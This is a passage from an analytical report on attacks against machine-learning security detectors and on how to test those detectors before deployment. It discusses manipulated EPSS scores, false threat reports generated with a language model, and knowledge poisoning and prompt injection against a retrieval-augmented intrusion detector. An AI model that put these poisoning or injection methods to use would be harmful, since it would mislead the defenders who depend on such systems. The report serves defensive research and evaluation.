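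The planted signals probably caused the change, since the score had changed only once before, more than a year earlier. But Ikar tried this on only one flaw and didn't track a similar flaw for comparison. The result also doesn't show whether the tweets or the repository had more effect. Exploit Intel now marks the repository as a "stub", so checking the contents of published code can expose this trick. Empirical Security also reports that version 5 uses a better classifier for attack code.

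A larger campaign might do more, and fake popularity is cheap to buy. *4.5 Million (Suspected) Fake Stars in GitHub* (2024) lists sellers who charge between $0.10 and $2.00 for a star, GitHub's equivalent of a "like". EPSS version 3 didn't use stars as an input, so the listings are evidence of a market for fake signals but don't show a way to change EPSS scores.

Planted signals would mostly raise scores, so it is easier to promote an unimportant flaw than to hide a dangerous one. But an attacker could hide a dangerous flaw by promoting others above it. Suppose a company can fix the 1,550 highest-ranked of its 10,000 open flaws this month, and the flaw the attacker wants to use ranks 1,500th. Raising 51 lower-ranked flaws above it would move it to 1,551st, and the company would not fix it that month.

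### False threat reports

Cyber threat intelligence consists of reports and data about attackers, their tools and the weaknesses they exploit. Much of it first appears on social media, forums and blogs, so some organisations use classifiers to pick out the relevant posts. Shafee, Bessani and Ferreira (2025), in *False Alarms, Real Damage*, tested how easily false material could get past these classifiers. They had a language model rewrite 11,074 real security tweets so that they still looked like security alerts but described something unrelated to security. Three analysts then removed 1,340 texts that didn't look convincing.

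The table shows the percentage of rewritten texts that each classifier accepted as security-related, before and after the researchers improved their instructions to the language model. The last column covers longer texts based on threat reports.

| Classifier | First attempt | Improved tweets | Longer texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised neural network | 87 | 97 | 96 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 51 | 75 | 76 |
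| ChatGPT-5-mini | 51 | 68 | 69 |

Shafee and colleagues call these figures false positive rates, but they apply only to texts written to fool a classifier. The rates would presumably be much lower on ordinary posts about football or the weather. The 97% figure also excludes texts that the analysts rejected, and counting those as failed attempts lowers it to 85%. The researchers had improved their instructions by testing the results on the specialised network, so comparing that network with ChatGPT is somewhat unfair to the network.

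In another way, the experiment understates the problem. The classifiers only had to decide whether a text was about security, and an invented report of a break-in at a real bank is about security. A classifier that accepted the report would be correct, so filtering by topic does not protect against false reports on that topic.

False reports that the classifier accepts can create a lot of work for the analysts who read them. The specialised network accepted 9,402 of the rewritten tweets, and reading them at ten minutes each would fill about 196 eight-hour shifts. The researchers produced each one with a single request to a language model. They also made ten paraphrases of every real security tweet, and the network accepted 88% of the paraphrases. They measured only what got past the classifier, not how analysts coped. Software could group many of the paraphrases so that an analyst needed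 to read only one from each group.

The false reports can also enter the training data if the system retrains on reports that analysts have confirmed. Shafee and colleagues simulated this by adding the 9,402 accepted tweets in stages, all labelled as security-related. The network's F1 score was 0.93 after the first 500, 0.90 after 4,500 and 0.57 after all of them. By then, nearly half of the examples labelled as security-related were false, a far larger share than in the poisoning experiments on malware classifiers. The simulation assumed that analysts would confirm every false tweet. In the study, the analysts knew the texts were fake and judged whether they looked real without checking any facts. An analyst at work could look up a CVE number and find that it belonged to a different flaw or didn't exist, so the fall to 0.57 is closer to a worst case than to a likely result.

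### Poisoned knowledge stores

A false record can mislead some systems without retraining. In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches a store of past records for those most like the current case and gives them to a language model along with the question. *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (Apurba, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) describes a network intrusion detection system of this kind that the team built. An attacker who can add to the store, perhaps through a shared threat feed, can insert records of real attacks relabelled as harmless. When a similar attack happens, the search finds these records first and gives the model apparent evidence that such traffic is safe.

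Their defence lowers the rank of suspicious records instead of deleting them. One part penalises records that are not very similar to the current traffic, which does little against this attack because the attacker's records are similar by design. Another looks for planted instructions. The most useful part checks each record's label against its content. It measures the record's distance from the average record of every class, and if the nearest class isn't the one on the label, it applies the penalty

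(distance to labelled class − distance to nearest class) / distance to labelled class.

If a record labelled harmless is 0.8 from the average harmless record and 0.2 from the average denial-of-service attack, the penalty is 0.75. The system subtracts 30% of this, or 0.225, from the record's search score.

When 1% of the store was poisoned, the defended system recovered all of the performance that the undefended system had on clean data. When 30% was poisoned, it recovered 57% of that performance. Planted instructions changed the system's verdict 0.6% to 2.4% of the time when it retrieved several records at once, compared with 35% to 55% when it retrieved only one.

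The system's poor baseline performance limits how useful these results are. On a test set of 499 flows, its F1 score averaged over ten classes was 0.27 without any attack, while an ordinary tree-based model scored 0.68. If the 57% is a simple ratio of F1 scores, the defended system scored about 0.15 at the highest level of poisoning, not far above what guessing would score. Apurba and colleagues accept that it can't replace an ordinary classifier and suggest using the two together.

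The label check also depends on the record containing enough information to reveal a false label, as network traffic often does. A written claim that a criminal group has begun exploiting a certain flaw does not contain enough, so someone has to compare it with other evidence.

### Corroboration, source weighting and stated uncertainty

As with votes from antivirus products, a second source helps only if its evidence is independent. Suppose one in 100 claims of a certain kind is true, and a news site is 12 times as likely to publish a true claim as a false one. A report on that site raises the probability to about 11%. A report on a second site with the same record, based on separate evidence, raises it to 59%. If the second site copied the first, the probability stays at 11%. Shafee and colleagues note that news outlets and threat feeds repeat false claims of data theft before anyone has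 checked them.

Agreement between vulnerability scores is only weak evidence that they are right, because the scores can share inputs. Version 3 of EPSS, for example, used severity metrics and CISA's list, so it isn't independent of either. Researchers also disagree about whether to combine scores. Hellsten and colleagues propose two ways of doing so, while Koscinski and colleagues warn that averaging may add more confusion than clarity. Whether combining scores makes sense depends on what they measure. An average of a probability and a severity rating has no clear meaning, whereas multiplying the probability of an attack by the damage it would do gives the expected damage, which is a sensible basis for a decision.

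Confirmed exploitation is better evidence than any score, and FIRST's own guidance, quoted in Risk Based Prioritization's *Introduction to EPSS*, is that it should override the forecast. But waiting for confirmation can delay a response. Shafee and colleagues cite earlier work that found relevant tweets up to 148 days before a flaw appeared in the NVD. A team could act on a single unconfirmed report when the action takes little effort, such as checking whether it uses the affected product, and require confirmation before it shuts down a server or adds the report to its training data.

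Forecasters can limit the effect of planted evidence by giving less weight to sources that anyone can write to, rather than discarding them. Exploit-DB, for example, checks that submitted attack code works, while GitHub doesn't. But in 2022, GitHub gained 1,591 published exploits, compared with 196 on Exploit-DB and 94 in Metasploit, so a forecast that ignored GitHub would miss most new attack code. The weights need regular review because a trusted source can decline in quality or an attacker can take it over.

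EPSS conveys some uncertainty by giving a probability, but a score of 1% doesn't show how good the evidence behind it is. The sensors may have had good coverage and recorded almost no attacks, or they may be unable to detect attacks on that kind of device. Publishing a note on sensor coverage and missing database fields beside each score would help users tell these cases apart. Ikar recommends investigating any significant change in a score, which would be practical only if "significant" were defined strictly, because an average of 677 flaws changed score each day in a study cited by Hellsten and colleagues.

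## What to test before a detector is deployed

Careful testing before deployment can reveal many of the failures described so far, including wrong labels, too many false alarms, and a detector that has learned the quirks of a laboratory. It can't rule out every failure, because attackers can keep searching for weaknesses afterward.

### Guidance and law

Most official guidance on AI security, including the documents described here, is voluntary, though a customer can make it a condition of a contract. NIST publishes Vassilev and colleagues' catalogue of attacks, which developers can use to decide what to test for. In December 2025 it also released a preliminary draft of a cybersecurity profile for AI. In May 2025 security agencies from the United States, Britain, Australia and New Zealand issued joint advice on protecting the data that AI systems use, including by recording where the data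 come from. ETSI, a European standards body, has a baseline security standard for AI that covers testing before release.

The EU's AI Act imposes binding duties, but the most relevant ones apply only to systems classed as high-risk. Article 10 requires the data used to train and test these systems to be relevant, representative and as free of errors as possible. Article 15 requires the systems to be suitably accurate, robust and secure, with protection against poisoning and evasion.

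These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them, partly because the technical standards for meeting them were late. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as critical infrastructure. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that once the EU publishes the standards in its Official Journal, companies that follow them will be presumed to comply.

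Most threat detectors will probably remain outside the high-risk rules even then. Recital 55, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure*, excludes components meant solely for cybersecurity from the critical infrastructure category. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* reports that the European Commission takes the same position in its draft guidelines. A tool that scores employees for suspicious behaviour might still count as workforce management, which Annex III also lists as a high-risk use.

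A detector built into a regulated product is more likely to be classed as high-risk. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), AI used for cybersecurity can be a safety component of such a product if its failure (including false positives, false negatives and drift) could endanger people or property. The product must also require assessment by an outside body. A detector inside a hospital's infusion pump might qualify if a false alarm could stop the pump. One that only guards a power station's network would not, although its failure could do far more harm. The guidelines were still a draft when the consultation on them closed on 23 July 2026, according to Mondaq's *Who Bears Responsibility For AI In Arbitration?*.

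Some buyers may ask for more than the law does. Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, propose that developers working for the US Defense Department write an "assurance case" before a system enters service. An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system will do its job without unacceptable risk. They warn that separate reviews can each approve a system that is easy to fool. For example, a team hired to break into the software may test only for familiar flaws, without trying inputs altered to mislead the model.

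### Ten ways a test can mislead

A detector's excellent test results may come from a poor test. Arp and colleagues identified ten common pitfalls in research on machine learning for security.

| Pitfall | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Sampling bias | The data don't represent the real problem |
| Label inaccuracy | Labels are wrong or change over time |
| Data snooping | Training uses information that nobody would have in practice, such as later files |
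| Spurious correlations | The model learns shortcuts unrelated to the threat |
| Biased parameter selection | Researchers choose settings, such as the alert threshold, using the test data |
| Inappropriate baseline | Researchers don't compare the detector with simpler or existing methods |
| Inappropriate performance measures | The reported score hides something that matters in use, such as false alarms |
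| Base-rate fallacy | Researchers interpret the results without allowing for how rare attacks are |
| Lab-only evaluation | Nobody tries the detector in realistic conditions |
| Inappropriate threat model | The test ignores attacks on the detector itself |

Two researchers independently checked each of the 30 papers in the review. They found sampling bias, at least in part, in 90% of the papers and data snooping in 73%. Poor performance measures, lab-only evaluation and inappropriate threat models each affected more than half. Every paper had at least three of the ten pitfalls, and the papers discussed only 22% of the instances.

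Arp and colleagues contacted 135 of the researchers who wrote the papers, and the 49 who replied largely accepted the findings. On average, they thought that 2.77 of the pitfalls affected their own work, and 92% agreed that lab-only evaluation is common in the field. But the replies covered only 13 of the 30 papers, and people who disliked the findings may have been less likely to answer.

Arp and colleagues also ran experiments to measure how much damage these pitfalls do. In one, they trained DREBIN, the Android malware detector, on 10,000 harmless apps from Google Play and 1,000 malicious apps from Chinese app stores. It missed 3.6% of the malware. When the malicious apps also came from Google Play, it missed 15.4%, but its accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%, a drop that is easy to overlook. The detector had partly learned to recognise which store an app came from, and the address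 play.google.com was among its five strongest signs that an app was harmless. Malware that gets into Google's store may also be better disguised, which could explain some of the difference.

Later reviews found similar problems in newer kinds of system. Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Shadows*, checked 72 papers on language models and security for nine pitfalls. Every paper had at least one pitfall, and the papers discussed only 15.7% of the instances found. Three of the researchers also worked on the earlier review, so this confirmation isn't fully independent. For security systems trained by reinforcement learning, *SoK* (2026) describes related pitfalls, such as training in a simulated environment that doesn't match the real one.

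The most common problem Evertz and colleagues found was failure to identify the exact model, which fully affected 73.6% of the papers they reviewed. In their test on hateful social media posts, one version of GPT-4 detected 82% of them and another detected 41%. A security team that relies on a language model should therefore record which version it tested and repeat the test whenever the supplier changes the model. Test data that leaks into the training data can also raise a detector's score. When the researchers put 20% of the test examples into the training data for a vulnerability detector, its F1 score rose by about 0.08 to 0.11.

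Reproducing a published result isn't enough to protect a buyer from these problems. *Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs* (2026) reports that rerunning a paper's code often fails to reveal deeper flaws. If the original test used the wrong data, the rerun will use it too.

### A test plan for one malware detector

Suppose a company wants a detector to scan the 100,000 new files that reach its computers each day, about 10 of which are malicious.

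The team should begin with the training data. Marshall and colleagues suggest asking who can contribute to the data and how anyone would notice tampering. A simple check is to pick 20 training files at random and ask the developer to show where each file and its label came from.

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, recommend attaching a digital signature to each file and its label, which would expose any later change to either. But a signature doesn't help if the label was wrong when somebody signed it. The poisoned copies of TikTok in Lan and colleagues' experiment could all have had valid signatures.

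Next, an analyst should check a random sample of labels by hand, perhaps 300 files marked harmless and 300 marked malicious. At 80 files a day, this would take seven and a half working days. Arp and colleagues warn against removing examples with uncertain labels from the test data. EMBER2024 removes them, which makes its test easier than real use.

The team should then divide the files by date. For example, it could train the model on files from January to September, choose the alert threshold using October's files, and test the result on files from November and December. If the team adjusts the threshold after seeing the test result, it needs new test files, because it has used the old ones to choose a setting. It should also run the company's current antivirus product and a simple model on the same test files. Scores from separate studies are a poor basis for choosing a product because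 such studies can contradict one another, as Le found.

The test set can contain a larger share of malware than the company receives, as long as the team recalculates the precision for the actual share. With a detection rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.01%, the company would get about 9 true alerts and 10 false ones each day. With a false positive rate of 0.1%, it would get about 100 false ones. Suppose the company decides, before seeing any results, that it will accept a false positive rate of no more than 0.01%.

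### How many trials are enough

If a detector wrongly flags a share *p* of harmless files, the chance that it flags none of *n* independent files is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate reasonably consistent with a clean result is the one that makes this chance 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

If the detector raises no false alarms on 30,000 harmless files, the team can be 95% confident that its false positive rate is below about 0.01%. Likewise, if none of 300 altered malicious files gets through, the team can be 95% confident that the evasion rate for files of that kind is below about 1%.

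| Independent trials | Upper limit with no failures | Upper limit with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.16% |
| 30,000 | 0.010% | 0.016% |

A detector whose true evasion rate is just over the limit still has almost a 5% chance of passing. A team that tests 20 such detectors should expect about one to pass by luck. The team also has to decide in advance how many failures it will allow. To show that evasion is below 1% while allowing one failure, it would need about 475 trials.

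The trials must also be independent. If the 30,000 harmless files are near-copies of only 300 programs, the detector will probably give all the copies of a program the same verdict. The test then provides about as much evidence as 300 trials, and the upper limit on the false-alarm rate is closer to 1% than 0.01%. For this company, that means up to 1,000 false alarms a day instead of 10.

The 1% limit on evasion has a more serious weakness. It holds only if future attacks are like random draws from the same source as the 300 test files, but an attacker chooses which file to send. Suppose one in every 1,000 altered versions of a malicious program gets past the detector. A test on 300 random versions would find no evasions 74% of the time, and the team would correctly conclude that fewer than 1% of versions evade detection. But an attacker with a copy of the detector could try 3,000 versions,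 with a 95% chance of finding at least one that works, and could then succeed in every attack by sending only that one.

More random trials might reveal this weakness, but the attacker could also use a method that the test didn't include. The limit on false alarms is more dependable because nobody chooses ordinary files to cause them, but it doesn't cover deliberate attempts to overwhelm analysts with false alarms, which Marshall and colleagues list as a separate attack.

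### Adaptive attacks, silent trials and rollback

The team therefore needs someone to try to beat the detector. Arp and colleagues recommend assuming an attacker who studies the system and adapts to it, and giving the testers full knowledge of the model where possible. For this detector, the company might give two specialists a copy and ten working days. They should try both gradient-based attacks and simple tricks, such as compressing the program, and run each altered file in a sandbox to check that it still works.

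This test measures how much effort it takes to evade the detector and doesn't produce a rate. If the specialists find a working evasion on the third day, the company learns that a skilled attacker with a copy of the detector might need less than a week. If they find nothing, the company learns only that those two people couldn't do it in ten days.

After that, the detector can run on the company's real files for a month, recording what it would have done without blocking anything, while the existing defences stay in place. This will show whether it raises false alarms about the company's own software, fails to read some files or slows the computers down. It would process 30,000 files in under eight hours, but those files might not include the payroll program that runs once a month or the next large software update.

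A silent trial is a poor way to find missed malware. About 300 malicious files would arrive in 30 days, and a detector that missed 10% of them would miss 30 files among 3 million. An analyst who checked 80 random unflagged files a day, or 2,400 in all, would have about a 98% chance of finding none of the 30.

Raff and colleagues recommend random checks because they give an upper bound on how common attacks are. Here the bound would be about 0.125%, or 125 files a day, more than 12 times the number of malicious files that actually arrive. Comparing the detector's verdicts with other scanners' and rescanning the files some weeks later would probably find more of the missed malware.

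Before the company lets the detector block files, it should practise restoring the previous version. To do this, it needs to keep the old model, its threshold and the matching software for computing features. It should also decide what would trigger a rollback, such as 50 alerts in a day or a block on a widely used program. Going back one version won't help if poisoned files entered the training data six months ago, so the developer needs dated copies of the data and of several earlier models. An older model may also miss threats that the newer one had learned to catch.

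Retraining produces a different detector, so one round of testing isn't enough. Kapusta and colleagues call for new checks at regular intervals or after significant events. The tests on stored files can run automatically after every retraining, while the ten-day attack might be practical only once or twice a year.

### How much effort is proportionate

Raff and colleagues argue that most organisations don't need a model hardened against attack. They say hardening can multiply the computing needed for training by 100 to more than 1,000, although the ten-step adversarial training described earlier needs only about 11 times as much. Hardening also usually makes a model less accurate on ordinary inputs. They prefer cheaper measures, such as restricting who can use the model and checking some of its decisions by hand.

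Their argument rests on a simple cost model. Let *A* be the accuracy of an ordinary model, *z* the accuracy that hardening would lose, and *p* the share of inputs that are attacks on the model. In their equations, attacks always fool the ordinary model, but the hardened model makes no more mistakes on attacks than on other inputs. If every mistake costs the same, and training costs nothing, hardening breaks even when

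*z* = *Ap*.

If a detector is 95% accurate and attacks make up 1% of inputs, hardening it is worthwhile only if this lowers its accuracy by less than 0.95 percentage points.

Missing an attack usually costs much more than an ordinary mistake. If it costs *k* times as much, the same comparison gives

*z* = *kpA* / (1 − *p* + *kp*).

Suppose one of the company's 100,000 daily files is malware altered to evade this detector, and the detector is otherwise almost always right. If all mistakes are equally harmful, hardening is worthwhile only if it adds less than about one mistake a day. If missing the altered file is 1,000 times as harmful as an ordinary mistake, hardening could add almost 1,000 mistakes a day and still be worthwhile. But checking that many false alarms at ten minutes each would take 21 eight-hour shifts a day, so the company would probably reject the hardened model because its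 analysts wouldn't have time.

Companies also rarely know *p* or *k*. Raff and colleagues based their estimates on judgement, including a near-zero chance of poisoning for the average company. The value of *p* can also change, because attackers look for the easiest way in. Raff and colleagues warn that attacking models will eventually become the easiest way in if companies improve only their other defences.

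Raff and colleagues make exceptions for governments, banks, companies that supply models to others, and products that attackers can take apart on their own machines, such as antivirus software. They conclude that a hardened model was one of the few workable remedies for the evasion of Cylance's product.

Arp and colleagues are stricter about testing, calling an evaluation of attacks "not an add-on but rather a mandatory component" of security research, because results from a system that is easy to attack can't be trusted. Their rule is for researchers who publish detectors, and it doesn't mean that every company has to harden every model. Testing is much cheaper than hardening. The two specialists in the example would need 20 working days in total, and their results would help the company decide whether hardening was worth the cost. I think a test by someone with full knowledge of the model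 is worth paying for when attackers can buy or download the detector. For a hidden network detector, a shorter test with simple tricks such as random padding may be enough.

There is little public evidence about what organisations test. Raff and colleagues cite a 2020 study of 28 companies in 11 industries, in which only six were ready to assign staff to building hardened models. They also cite studies from 2021 and 2022 as evidence that most practitioners knew nothing about attacks on machine learning. These findings are old and don't focus on security products, and a company could test a model without having staff to harden it. To find out whether a supplier has tested its detector against an adaptive attacker, a buyer will have to ask who carried out the attack, how long they had and what they were allowed to know.
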